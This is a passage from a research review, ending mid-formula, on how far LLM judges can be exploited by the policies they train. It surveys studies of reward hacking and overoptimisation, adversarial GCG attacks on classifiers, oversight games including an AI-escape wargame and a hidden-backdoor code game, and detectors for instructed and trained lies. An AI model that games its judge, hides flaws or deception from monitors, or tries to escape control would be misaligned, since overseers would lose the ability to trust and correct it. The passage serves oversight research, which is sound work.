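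The best recent judges do much better on some proofs. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), DeepSeek's reasoning model accepted 28 of 53 flawed proofs, while Gemini 3.1 accepted none. The most common mistake in that paper, among models of every level, was objecting to sound proofs. That mistake wastes training signal but doesn't reward a wrong answer.

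Checking a factual answer may be no easier than producing one, because a model that doesn't know a date usually can't confirm it by reasoning. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that models were better at verifying facts than at producing them, but only within a certain range of exposure to those facts in training.

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains how checking an answer can be harder than producing one when a task has many acceptable answers, as essays and research plans do. For example, anyone can write down two networks with different structures by giving them different numbers of links, but nobody knows a fast method for telling whether any two given networks differ in structure. Similarly, the writer of an essay can keep to claims that are easy to support, while the judge has to assess whatever the writer chose to include or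 leave out. The surest way to check a research plan may be to carry it out, which usually takes far more work than writing it.

### More resources for the judge

A developer can make up for some of these weaknesses by giving the judge resources that the policy lacks. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asked for a letter written entirely in capitals with at least 40 Os. Qwen3-8B judged two attempts by reading them. It counted 23 Os in the first and 20 in the second, and preferred the second. The real counts were 58 and 60, and the second attempt wasn't entirely in capitals. A judge of the same size that wrote and ran a short program correctly chose the first.

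Access to code did little by itself. Qwen3-8B picked the correct one of two answers 65.5% of the time without code and 65.7% with it. When it scored one answer at a time, code lowered its accuracy from 61.1% to 56.7%. Xu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the model to judge with code, on about 26,000 examples with known preferences. Its accuracy rose to 75.7% when choosing between two answers and 70.3% when scoring one at a time. To separate the effect of the tool from that of the training, they also trained judges on the same data without code. Those judges did worse than the ones trained with code on reasoning and following instructions, but slightly better on chat and safety, where a program has little to compute.

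Looking things up can make a bigger difference on questions of fact. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Qwen judge assessed answers to PopQA, a collection of factual questions. It was right 44% of the time from memory and 88% when it could consult retrieved passages. Retrieval helped every judge on every set of questions, though often by less than 10 percentage points.

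More thinking time helps judges most on hard problems that have a definite answer. When Pandit and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, from low to high, its score for grading proof steps rose from 61.5 to 74.6 out of 100. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of correct steps approved and the share of wrong steps rejected, so a judge that approves everything scores zero. But *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports that judges on an easier task scored 96.4% with low effort and 96.5% with the default. On the task's ambiguous cases, accuracy was about 64% at both settings, which suggests that thinking longer doesn't settle a question whose standard is unclear.

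Developers can also ask the judge several times and combine the verdicts, but taking the majority verdict can make detection worse. Suppose each check has a 30% chance of noticing a particular flaw, independently of the others. With nine checks, there is a 96% chance that at least one notices it, but only about a 10% chance that a majority does. Majority voting makes a judge more consistent, so a judge that usually misses a flaw will miss it even more often. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) reports a severe case, in which voting cut the accuracy of GPT-OSS 20B on one set of altered items from 76.3% to 32.0%.

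*Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests a judge that rejects a proof as soon as any check finds an error. In the most efficient version, the judge reads the whole proof and then examines smaller and smaller pieces of it. On 1,000 olympiad-level proofs, this version cut the share of flawed proofs that GPT-5-mini accepted from about 34% to 18%, but it also cut the share of correct proofs accepted from 91.7% to 85.0%.

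Stronger judges seem to make fewer mistaken rejections when they are strict in this way. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 proofs that human graders had marked as correct but GPT-5 had rejected. In nine of them, GPT-5 had found a serious error that the graders had missed, and in another nine a minor one. Its other two objections were nonsense. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller open model, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense. This is good evidence for the detection view, since a developer can make a judge much stricter if its objections are usually sound.

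Giving a judge several different prompts can work better than repeating the same one. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) found in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* that judges often accept a flawed proof because they repeat its faulty reasoning or silently supply the missing argument. One of their prompts uses this tendency by telling the judge to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was more than trivial. With 12 different prompts, GPT-OSS-120B found the known error in 137 of 140 flawed proofs, although some of the prompts rejected up to 37% of correct ones. A second set of prompts accepted a proof only if at least 8 of 12 checks approved it. This raised the accuracy of small open models by up to 9.1 percentage points, enough in several cases to match much larger models.

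A policy can use many of the same resources as the judge. If it can run code, it will catch some of its own arithmetic slips, leaving fewer wrong answers for the judge to miss. But the remaining errors will tend to be ones that running code doesn't reveal, so running code helps the judge less against this policy than against one without tools. A policy with more thinking time can solve more problems honestly, but it can also write more convincing wrong answers. To give the judge a lasting advantage, the developer probably has to withhold something from the policy, such as documents that only the judge can consult.

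These accuracy figures also don't show how well a judge would hold up against a policy in training. Nine strict checks catch a flaw 96% of the time if each check has a 30% chance of detecting it, but only about 9% of the time if each has a 1% chance. A policy trained against such a judge would drift towards flaws that each check is unlikely to detect. Xu and colleagues used their judge to choose the best of several answers from a policy, and its choices were 3.9 to 6.7 percentage points more accurate than a competing judge's on the harder tasks. But choosing among finished answers puts much less pressure on a judge than a long training run does.

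The extra checks also take a lot of compute, because the judge has to assess every answer the policy writes in training. Twelve checks on each of the 16,000 answers in Wang's longest runs would have required 192,000 calls to the judge. Huang and colleagues describe existing systems that check each candidate proof 64 times, so a single olympiad problem can take thousands of calls.

### Training the judge on attacks

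A developer who discovers an exploit can add examples of it to the judge's training data. Training on flawed work seems to help judges in general, and *ProofVerifier* (2026) reports that training on proofs made judges more accurate at every model size it tested. It is less clear whether training on attacks helps the judge more than extra effort helps the attacker. The most extensive evidence comes from a study led by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation.

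Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, turned language models into classifiers that choose between two labels. They used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. Some tasks were simple, such as recognising spam or deciding whether a film review was positive. Two were closer to a judge's work, because the classifier read two conversations and chose the one in which the assistant was more helpful, in one task, or more harmless, in the other. No model reached 75% accuracy on either, even without an attack.

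The main attack, GCG, adds ten tokens to the end of the text and changes them one at a time. It uses the classifier's gradients, which show how each change would affect the output, to find the changes most likely to cause a mistake. An attack succeeds if the classifier misclassifies an example it previously got right.

Size alone didn't reliably protect the classifiers. On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. When the task was to pick the longer of two words, size made no apparent difference.

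Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers on successful attacks. In each round, they attacked the current classifier, added 200 attacked examples to a pool, and trained the classifier on 1,000 examples drawn from this pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models learned more from each example, so they needed fewer rounds to become equally robust. But they needed more computing power in total, because each round uses more on a larger model. According to an appendix to *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, the smallest Pythia models went through 60 rounds of training against the main attack and the largest only 5. Those 5 rounds would still have used far more computing power, because the largest model is so much bigger.

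Howe and colleagues measured how much computing power an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time after the defender has used a given amount on training. They plotted the results on logarithmic scales, where a slope of 1 would mean that an attacker has to double its computing power whenever the defender does. The slope was below 1 for every model, so the attacker gains ground when both sides double. They give no exact slopes, but if the slope were 0.5, for example, an attacker would need only 41% more computing power to maintain its 2% success rate when the defender doubles its own.

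However, when defenders used the same fraction of the original training compute on defence, attackers had to use a larger fraction to fool a larger model. Howe and colleagues conclude that attack outpaces defence at every size they studied, but that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues.

Part of this advantage comes from measuring attacks by the compute they use. Each attempt requires running the classifier, so a larger classifier takes more compute to attack even if the number of attempts is the same. When a judge trains a policy, the developer supplies that compute, and the policy gets one attempt with every answer it writes. Before any training on attacks, larger Pythia models took more attempts to fool than smaller ones, but Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took roughly the same number.

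The study concerns attacks on classifiers, but a judge whose verdicts serve as rewards faces a different opponent, the policy being trained. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024), an earlier post by some of the same researchers, connects the two by describing reward hacking as a "student" model exploiting a "teacher". But GCG remains the same algorithm as the classifier grows and only gets more computing power, whereas in self-supervised improvement the policy becomes more capable along with the judge. The trend in the defender's favour would hold there only if the judge's new ability improved its defences more than the policy's new ability improved its exploits.

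In some ways a policy is a weaker attacker than GCG. It receives only rewards, not the judge's gradients, and a KL penalty discourages it from writing strings of nonsense. But a policy that learns a style of wrong answer the judge accepts can use it on thousands of problems, whereas GCG has to start again for each text.

Defenses that a judge learns from one exploit would also have to work against others. Larger classifiers trained on attacks at the end of a text resisted attacks placed slightly earlier fairly well, but no size of classifier reliably resisted attacks at the beginning. The 2024 post suggests that larger models may learn something like a rule to ignore strange final tokens, which would not help a judge catch a missing case in a fluent proof.

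The hardest condition to meet is knowing which answers are exploits. In these experiments the correct labels required no extra work, because spam remains spam when someone adds ten meaningless tokens to it. A flawed proof that fools the judge has no such label. If the judge labels its own training data, it will mark that proof as correct, and further training will reinforce the mistake. Naik and colleagues relied on human grades to choose their prompts, and Xu and colleagues needed known preferences to train their judge. To keep repairing a judge this way, a developer needs correct labels for at least a sample of the policy's answers, and the sample has to include the exploits.

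## The case that the answer differs from task to task

A third view is that neither side has a general advantage. Extra ability might help policies more when the task is writing code and judges more when the task is weighing arguments. E(c, c) would then rise with c on some tasks and fall on others. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) give the clearest version of this view in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had language models play four games in which an adversary tries to get away with something and an overseer tries to stop it, and measured how much each side gained from greater general ability. The policy in the training loop corresponds roughly to the adversary, and the judge to the overseer.

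### Two ratings for each model

A model can be good at deceiving others and bad at noticing deception, so Engels and colleagues gave each model one rating as an adversary and another as an overseer. The ratings work like Elo ratings in chess. The researchers paired the overseers with the adversaries, recorded who won, and chose the ratings that best fitted the results. The overseer's chance of winning is then

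$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_A - R_O)/400}},$$

where R_O is the overseer's rating and R_A the adversary's. An overseer wins half its games against an adversary with the same rating, 24% if it is 200 points behind, and 9% if it is 400 points behind.

To measure general ability, they used each model's score on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that rates chat models by which answers people prefer. They expected a model's rating R in a game to depend on its general score g in three stages:

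$$R(g) = \begin{cases} R_1 & \text{if } g \le g_1 \\ R_1 + m\,(g - g_1) & \text{if } g_1 < g < g_2 \\ R_2 & \text{if } g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

Below a general ability of g₁, a model is too weak to play properly, and a little more ability makes no difference. Between g₁ and g₂, each point of general ability adds m points to its rating in the game. Above g₂, it already plays as well as anyone can.

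The first test was a counting game. Two players take turns counting up from 1, saying one to four numbers each turn, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by ending their turns on 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. The models wrote programs that played one another, and the ratings went through all three stages, levelling off once models had found the winning strategy. The curve fitted the weaker models less well.

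In the middle stage, the ability with the steeper slope m grows faster. Suppose an adversary and an overseer start with equal ratings and each gains 400 points of general ability. If the adversary's slope is 1.5 and the overseer's is 1.0, the adversary gains 600 rating points and the overseer gains 400. The overseer is then 200 points behind and wins 24% of games. If the slopes were swapped, the overseer would win 76%.

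The side that gains more may still be losing. If the overseer had started 300 points ahead in the first case, it would have won 85% of games at the start and still 64% after both sides had gained 400 points. The adversary would catch up only after 600. Someone who tested models at only one level of ability would conclude that oversight works well and miss the trend.

The slopes also stop mattering once a task reaches its upper limit, as Countdown does for a judge that checks solutions without mistakes.

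### Who gained more in each game

Engels and colleagues used 14 models, from Llama 3.2 3B to the version of GPT-4o that ChatGPT ran in early 2025. In one of their games, Mafia, five villagers acted as overseers against one secret mafia member, who eliminated a villager each night. By day all the players discussed who the mafia member might be and voted someone out. The ratings of both sides rose with the models' general ability, but the villagers' rating rose faster.

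In the debate game, two debaters argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge decides who is right. Judges improved as their general ability rose on three of four sets of questions and barely changed on the fourth, while the debaters' rating stayed roughly flat. That rating can stay flat even if more capable models argue better, because both debaters count as the adversary, and when they improve, the one defending the correct answer becomes more persuasive too. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024), whose setup this game follows, found that stronger debaters made judges slightly more accurate.

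In ordinary training, no opponent points out a policy's errors, so the debate result is mainly relevant to developers who add one. Sudhir and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that existing debate experiments don't generalise to other kinds of oversight. To allow fairer comparisons, they propose measuring how much each method favours a model that tells the truth over one that deceives.

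The wargame takes place at a fictional company whose AI tries to escape while a monitor tries to stop it. Every simulated month, each side submits five actions and a third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, writes an account of what happened. After five months, Gemini decides whether the AI escaped. More able monitors won more often. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* describes the adversaries' rating as mostly constant, while the team's summary post of the same name describes it as rising slowly. In both descriptions, the monitors' rating rose more than the adversaries'.

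This result may depend as much on the narrator as on the players. In 12% of the transcripts, the AI tries to manipulate a scientist called Dr Anya Sharma, a character who seems to come from a chatbot website. The adversaries also used much the same strategies regardless of ability, which may be why the more capable ones didn't win more.

In the code game, the adversary takes a working program and adds a hidden flaw. It wins if the program still passes its usual tests, goes wrong in a case the adversary chose, and gets past an overseer looking for such flaws. Overseers began well ahead, and even the strongest adversaries won no more than about half their games against the weakest overseers. But the adversaries' rating climbed steeply with general ability, while the overseers' rating hardly rose.

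However, more capable adversaries were no better at hiding a flaw that worked. They won more often because they produced working flaws more often. Suppose a weak model writes a working flaw 30% of the time and a strong one 70%, and the overseer misses 40% of the working flaws from either. The adversary's win rate then rises from 12% to 28%, even though the strong model hides flaws no better. The win rate can't go above 40% unless models get better at hiding flaws, so I expect the steep slope to flatten once they nearly always write flaws that work.

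The code game is less worrying for judge hacking than its slopes suggest, because more capable adversaries were no better at getting flaws past the overseer. But the flaws were often obvious to people, so the game may have given more capable models little room to be subtle.

### Chains of overseers

When no stronger model is available as overseer, a trusted model can oversee a somewhat more capable one, which then oversees a still more capable one. Engels and colleagues analysed this approach, which they call nested scalable oversight. If the chain covers a gap of Δ points of general ability in n equal steps, each overseer faces an adversary only Δ/n points above it. But the chain fails if any step fails, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

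Suppose both slopes are 1, overseers are rated 400 points above adversaries of the same general ability, and the chain has to cover a gap of 800 points. With one step, the adversary's extra 800 points put the overseer 400 points behind, with a 9% chance of winning. With two steps, each game is even, and the chance of winning both is 25%. With four, the overseer is 200 points ahead in each game and wins it 76% of the time, so the whole chain succeeds 33% of the time. A fifth step lowers this slightly, because the easier games don't make up for having one more to win.

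Without the 400-point lead, extra steps lower the success rate. A single step would succeed 1.0% of the time and two steps 0.8%. Engels and colleagues prove that, with slopes of 1, a single step is best whenever overseers and equally able adversaries are evenly matched. When overseers have an overwhelming lead, the best number of steps approaches 2.3 for every 400 points of general ability. Their simulations with other slopes suggest, as a rough rule for long chains, that extra steps help if overseers lead equally able adversaries on average over the range the chain covers.

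They then applied the analysis to their own games, using the number of steps that worked best for each:

| Game | Side that gains more from general ability | Estimated success over a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Code | Adversary | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Overseer | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other games, but a judge picking a side at random is right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the others. Mafia and the wargame both have slopes that favour the overseer, yet oversight chains still fail about nine times in ten in those games. A favourable slope evidently isn't enough when the overseer starts from a weak position and has a large gap to cover.

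In those two games and in debate, the best number of steps increases with the gap. In the code game, two steps are best over a middle range, but a single step is best for large gaps because adversaries eventually overtake overseers of equal ability. According to the summary post, success falls to nearly zero once the gap reaches about 1,000 points, but in the paper, debate levels off near 50%.

The calculation treats the steps as independent, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real errors could compound or cancel out. It also assumes that a model becomes a trustworthy overseer once its own overseer has beaten it, which the games don't test because voting out a mafia player doesn't make it honest.

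### General ability as a predictor

The general scores of the 14 models range from 1,103 to 1,377, so a 400-point gap is wider than the 274 points between the weakest and strongest models in the study. Every figure in the table comes from extending fitted lines beyond the data, assuming that neither side levels off, so the success rates are best read as illustrations of the method. The slopes come from observed games, but only among models that are now far behind the best available.

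Chatbot Arena is also a doubtful measure of general ability because its scores reflect what people like in a chat. Engels and colleagues suggest this may be why weaker models fitted the counting game poorly. More fundamentally, detection may not depend on any single measure of ability.

In *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, Costa and Vicente (2025) tested ten models in 14,000 games of a simplified version of Mafia and found little sign that larger models were generally better at it. In the game's discussion, a villager must decide whether to believe the mafia member or a detective who knows who the mafia member is. Grok 3 Mini, a small and cheap model, detected the mafia member 85.7% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, then one of Anthropic's leading models, did so 50.6% of the time, which was no better than chance and worse than models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In one game, it told the detective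 that such an early accusation was risky but that "your certainty is compelling", then voted against the detective.

A simple game like this may mostly reflect how a model reacts to bold claims. Irrelevant details also affected the results. Players named Bob, for example, did about two percentage points better than players named Diana. But the villager's decision resembles a judge's, and results like Claude's would be unlikely if detection consistently improved with general ability.

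The formula that Costa and Vicente fitted to their games also gives detection a different role:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = v\,(m - d),$$

where p is the mafia's chance of winning, m measures how well the mafia member deceives, d how well the detective gets the truth across, and v how strongly the villager responds to the difference between them. A more responsive villager helps only if the detective is the more persuasive of the two. If the mafia member is ahead by 0.5, doubling v from 1 to 2 raises the mafia's chance from 62% to 73%. In the two-rating model, a better overseer always helps. In this one, a judge that pays closer attention to arguments can become easier to exploit when the wrong side argues better.

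The formula predicted the results of combinations the researchers didn't use to fit it, with 77% less error than always guessing 50%. It was least accurate for the games the mafia was most likely to win, which include the cases where closer attention does harm.

How often a model tries to deceive also varies with the task. *DecepEval* (2026) compared how often models deceived when induced to with their scores on related benchmarks. More capable models generally deceived less when using tools, but showed a weak tendency to deceive more when coding. In long tasks, the rate was often close to 100%, so ability could make little difference. Among models of similar coding ability, Anthropic's Claude models deceived more than OpenAI's GPT models. These rates measure how often models try to deceive, not how often they succeed, but they too suggest that general ability alone is a poor guide.

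The researchers' choices can also affect the results. *Lies We Can See* (2026) cites earlier work in which stronger models deceived more effectively in a text-based game. It warns that such findings may depend on the prompts and memory systems used, because the experiments didn't vary them separately.

### From instructed to trained deception

The adversaries in all four games deceived because they were prompted to, not because a judge had rewarded deception in training. Engels and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They would have preferred to train adversaries but couldn't train the proprietary models in their study.

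In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) give a reason to think the difference matters. At the UK's AI Security Institute, they prompted 31 open models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters to lie about trivia, and tested four ways of detecting the lies. One used a language model to read the chain of thought. The other three used the lying model's internal activations or the probabilities it assigned to certain answers. All four worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71.

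The researchers then trained 13 models to conceal something. One of these learned to assume that its user was a woman. It used feminine forms when translating a sentence into French, but claimed not to know when the user asked whether it believed they were male or female. On these models, the balanced accuracy of the three detectors that don't read the chain of thought fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on lies and on honest answers, so 0.50 is no better than chance.

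The judge that read the chain of thought still scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had built their models to state the hidden belief there. The experiment shows that a favourable trend on instructed lies may not carry over to trained deception. But all 13 models had 27 billion parameters, so it doesn't show whether trained deception becomes easier or harder to detect as models grow. Cooney and colleagues also didn't train their models against the detectors, which would have been a harder test.

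Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, trained policies under oversight. Their Llama models had between 1 and 405 billion parameters. At each model size, they built the policy, the reward model and a lie detector from the same original model, so all three increased in size together. This makes the study unusually close to a measurement of E(c, c).

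The detector read the original model's activations and flagged answers that looked deceptive. The researchers simulated two labellers choosing between a truthful answer and a lie. If the detector missed the lie, a cheap, easily fooled labeller chose the lie about 73% of the time. If the detector flagged it, a more careful labeller chose the lie only about 12% of the time. The researchers trained the reward model on these choices, then used it to train the policy.

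Larger models make better detectors, but a larger reward model can also learn the cheap labeller's preference for undetected lies more precisely and pass it on to the policy. When the researchers set the detector to catch 99% of lies, the share of the trained policy's answers that were undetected lies fell from 34% for the smallest model to 14% for the largest. This share fell reliably with model size only when the detector was set to catch at least 80% of lies. At settings of 80% or below, the larger reward models favoured undetected lies more strongly.

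Better detection doesn't fully explain the improvement. Larger models were already less deceptive before reinforcement learning began, and Hollinsworth and colleagues found that how deceptive a model was at the start generally mattered about as much as the reward model's preferences. They also kept the policy fairly close to its starting point, and acknowledge that very aggressive training might move it further. Still, the result is evidence that oversight can improve when everything is scaled up together, at least when the detector has access to the model's internals and correct labels to learn from.

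The method became much less practical when the detector was trained on a different set of lies. For Qwen models, such a detector wrongly flagged more than 30% of truthful answers when set to catch 90% of lies. The policies still produced few undetected lies, but a developer would have to pay careful labellers to review many truthful answers.

### Designing tasks that favour the judge

If the slopes depend on the task, developers may be able to change them by changing what they ask the judge to do. Engels and colleagues recommend looking for forms of oversight in which overseers start ahead and gain more from general ability.

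*FormalJudge* (2026) describes one attempt. A language model splits a request into small yes-or-no questions about an agent's work, such as whether the total cost is within the budget or whether a meal contains an allergen. It answers each question from the record of the agent's actions, ignoring the agent's explanations. A program that checks logical proofs then determines whether the answers together satisfy the request. The language model therefore never has to make an overall judgment, which a persuasive agent could influence.

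The test used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters as both judges and agents, on tasks where agents sometimes invented results instead of admitting failure. Ordinary judges were correct about 78 to 85% of the time when the agent was the smallest model, but only 62 to 71% when it was the largest. With the proof checker, accuracy stayed between 91 and 96%, and even the smallest judge did well against the largest agent. Using the proof checker therefore removed most of the advantage that larger agents had over ordinary judges.

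On other tasks, the proof checker helped less. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge, it was right about 71% of the smallest Qwen agent's work on tasks such as food delivery and travel booking, but only 64% of the largest one's. The ordinary judge was right about 61% and 59%. And on the same tasks, the ordinary judge did better on the much abler Gemini 3.0 Pro, at 74%. Even within one study, then, the effect of an agent's ability on a judge's accuracy changed direction from task to task. (Three strong models, including Claude Opus 4.5 itself, voted on the correct verdicts, so these figures measure agreement with a gold judge.)

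According to *FormalJudge*, most of the remaining errors arose when the language model turned a request into separate conditions or read the facts from the record. The proof checker can't correct either mistake. It works best where someone can list in advance every condition a good answer must satisfy, and a policy trained against it could still exploit any omission.

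## What happens when the judge or the policy is made larger

If the policy stays the same, a larger judge has both more skill and a larger lead over the policy. A developer choosing a judge for one policy has little reason to care which of these affects exploitation. The distinction matters in self-supervised improvement, where each new judge is more skilled than the last but has no larger lead, because the policy has improved too. If the judge's own skill determines how soon and how deeply a policy fools it, the exploitation between an equally able judge and policy, E(c, c), should fall as models improve. If only the lead matters, E(c, c) should stay about level. It would rise only if the policy's ability mattered more than the judge's.

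Engels and colleagues estimated such effects from games between models following instructions. Several other groups have trained policies against frozen judges and varied the size of one or both, which is closer to the situation in question.

### The first measurements

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the first detailed measurements, made at OpenAI with models from the GPT-3 family. A 6-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold judge and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used 90,000 of these pairs to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each one, without a KL penalty.

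The gold judge's score rose at first and later fell. One formula fitted the curves:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d),$$

where R is the policy's gain in the gold judge's score, d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β depend on the reward model. Roughly speaking, α describes how much the policy gains by moving away from its starting point, and β how quickly those gains wear off. (The formula breaks down very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.)

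Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is β times that distance. If training continues to e times the distance at the peak, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence there, the policy is no better than at the start.

A single value of α worked for reward models of every size, while β fell smoothly as they grew. If α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the gold score peaks at 7.4 nats, with a gain of 1.36. Lowering β to 0.4 moves the peak to 20.1 nats and raises the gain to 1.79. A policy can therefore train much longer against a larger reward model before its quality starts to fall. Gao and colleagues interpret the fall in β as a sign that reward models gradually become more reliable on unfamiliar answers as they grow. More training data also helped, although Aouad and colleagues later found that the benefit grows very slowly.

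Gao and colleagues then replaced the policy with one of 6 billion parameters. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, although they had expected the larger one to overoptimise substantially faster. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score was also almost the same. Both results held with reward models of 12 million and 3 billion parameters. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less. Its KL divergence also grew more slowly per training step, so its peak would, if anything, have taken more steps to reach.

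This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the lead decides. The larger policy cut the reward model's lead, or put it further behind, yet overoptimisation began at the same distance. But the researchers tried only two policy sizes, and they acknowledge that they could have missed a trend. Two sizes also can't rule out a threshold of the kind Pan and colleagues found in their simulations. (Wang writes that the result on policy size contradicted other internal findings at OpenAI, but the footnote in question concerns how much data reward models of different sizes need.)

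Gao and colleagues also doubted that their models could actively manipulate a reward model. They warned that the curves might no longer hold once models could do so.

### Larger judges and policies in creative writing

Results with newer models are less clear-cut. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained Qwen3 models to write short stories. Their gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained to predict which of two human-written stories received more votes on Reddit. It agreed with the votes on 79% of pairs it hadn't seen. They used its verdicts to train judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, then used those judges to train policies with 0.6 to 8 billion.

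Some judges named the better story immediately. Raychev and colleagues trained these "answer-only" judges directly on the gold judge's verdicts. Other judges wrote out their reasoning first and were trained with GRPO.

The policies learned through online direct preference optimization (DPO). Each policy writes two stories for a prompt, the judge compares them in both orders, and training makes the preferred story more likely relative to the other. The researchers saved some of each policy's stories every ten steps for about 460 steps. They gave these stories two Elo ratings, one based on the gold judge's choices and one based on the choices of the judge used in training.

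Larger answer-only judges produced better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the average of the five best gold ratings was 1,467 for a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1,513 for an 8-billion one and 1,630 for a 14-billion one. A policy with the highest of these ratings would win about 72% of comparisons against one with the lowest. Size helped less consistently among reasoning judges, where policies trained with the 8-billion-parameter judge were rated slightly higher than those trained with the 14-billion one, at 1,488 against 1,437.

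Raychev and colleagues varied the policy's size while keeping the judge at 4 billion parameters. Under a reasoning judge, the policies with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters reached their best gold ratings near the end of training, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. The largest policy still reached the highest peak, so a developer who stopped training at the right moment would have preferred it, but would have had less time to stop.

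After the peak, the 4-billion-parameter policy seems to have exploited its reasoning judge. Between steps 320 and 460, its rating from that judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. (These ratings come from a separate set of comparisons, so they aren't on the same scale as the ratings above.) Based on the gold ratings, the step-320 version would have won about 85% of comparisons with the step-460 version.

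Larger policies reached higher gold ratings and improved for longer under an answer-only judge. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at step 420 and the 8-billion one at step 450, close to the end of the recorded training.

The largest policy's early peak under the reasoning judge is the best evidence in these studies that a more capable policy exploits a fixed judge sooner. But each size was run only once, and the ratings were noisy. For example, in a related run with an untrained judge, the policy's gold rating jumped from 414 to 542 in ten steps. Still, it would be slightly surprising if noise alone produced this pattern, since the largest policy peaked first and the two smaller ones peaked last.

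The conflict with the earlier result may also be smaller than it seems, because Gao and colleagues located the peak by KL divergence and Raychev and colleagues by training steps. If the 8-billion-parameter policy moved away from its starting point faster, it could have peaked at a similar distance. The surviving KL measurements can't show whether it did, because the original analysis smoothed some of them and the researchers couldn't fully reconstruct how it had processed the rest.

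#### Accurate judges and useful judges

At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the answer-only judges did on a fixed set of human-written stories. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the answer-only judge produced the policy with the higher peak. The two kinds of judge were trained by different methods, so reasoning itself may not have caused the lower peaks.

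Successive versions of one judge showed the same pattern. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge every 50 steps during its training and used each version to train a policy. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.7% at the start to 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 79.2% version trained a better policy than the 82.3% version. Accuracy measures a judge's mistakes on one set of stories, while a policy in training writes new stories and moves towards whatever the judge overrates. A judge that makes fewer mistakes can therefore do more harm if the policy can reach those mistakes more easily.

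All these comparisons depend on a gold judge that was trained on human-written stories and then applied to increasingly unusual machine-written ones. The gold judge was also an answer-only Qwen3 model, so the answer-only judges may have shared its weaknesses. If so, a policy that exploited those weaknesses would have received higher ratings from the gold judge too.

There are signs that something like this happened. When the policy and an answer-only judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the policy's stories at its peak began with the same line. Weakening the penalty for moving away from the starting policy raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122 in the measurements that survive. Either the policies hadn't yet reached the point where going further does harm, or the gold judge couldn't detect it. Raychev and colleagues had a much larger Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories from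 policies trained by the two kinds of judge. It chose the answer-only policy's story in 42 of them, close to an even split.

The steady improvement of large policies under answer-only judges may therefore be partly unmeasured exploitation. The declines under reasoning judges were measured with the same gold judge, but in that case it at least disagreed with the training judge.

### Separating the judge's skill from its lead

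To separate skill from lead, Wang paired two policies with several judges so that some pairings had similar leads but different judges. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy faced seven judges from the Qwen2.5 (Alibaba), Llama 3 (Meta) and OLMo 2 (Allen Institute for AI) families. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy faced four of those judges and a smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B. Each of the 12 pairings had two to four runs.

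To measure a judge's skill before training, Wang used the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that the judge gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The judge's lead is

$$\text{lead} = \ln\frac{A}{1-A} - \ln\frac{s}{1-s},$$

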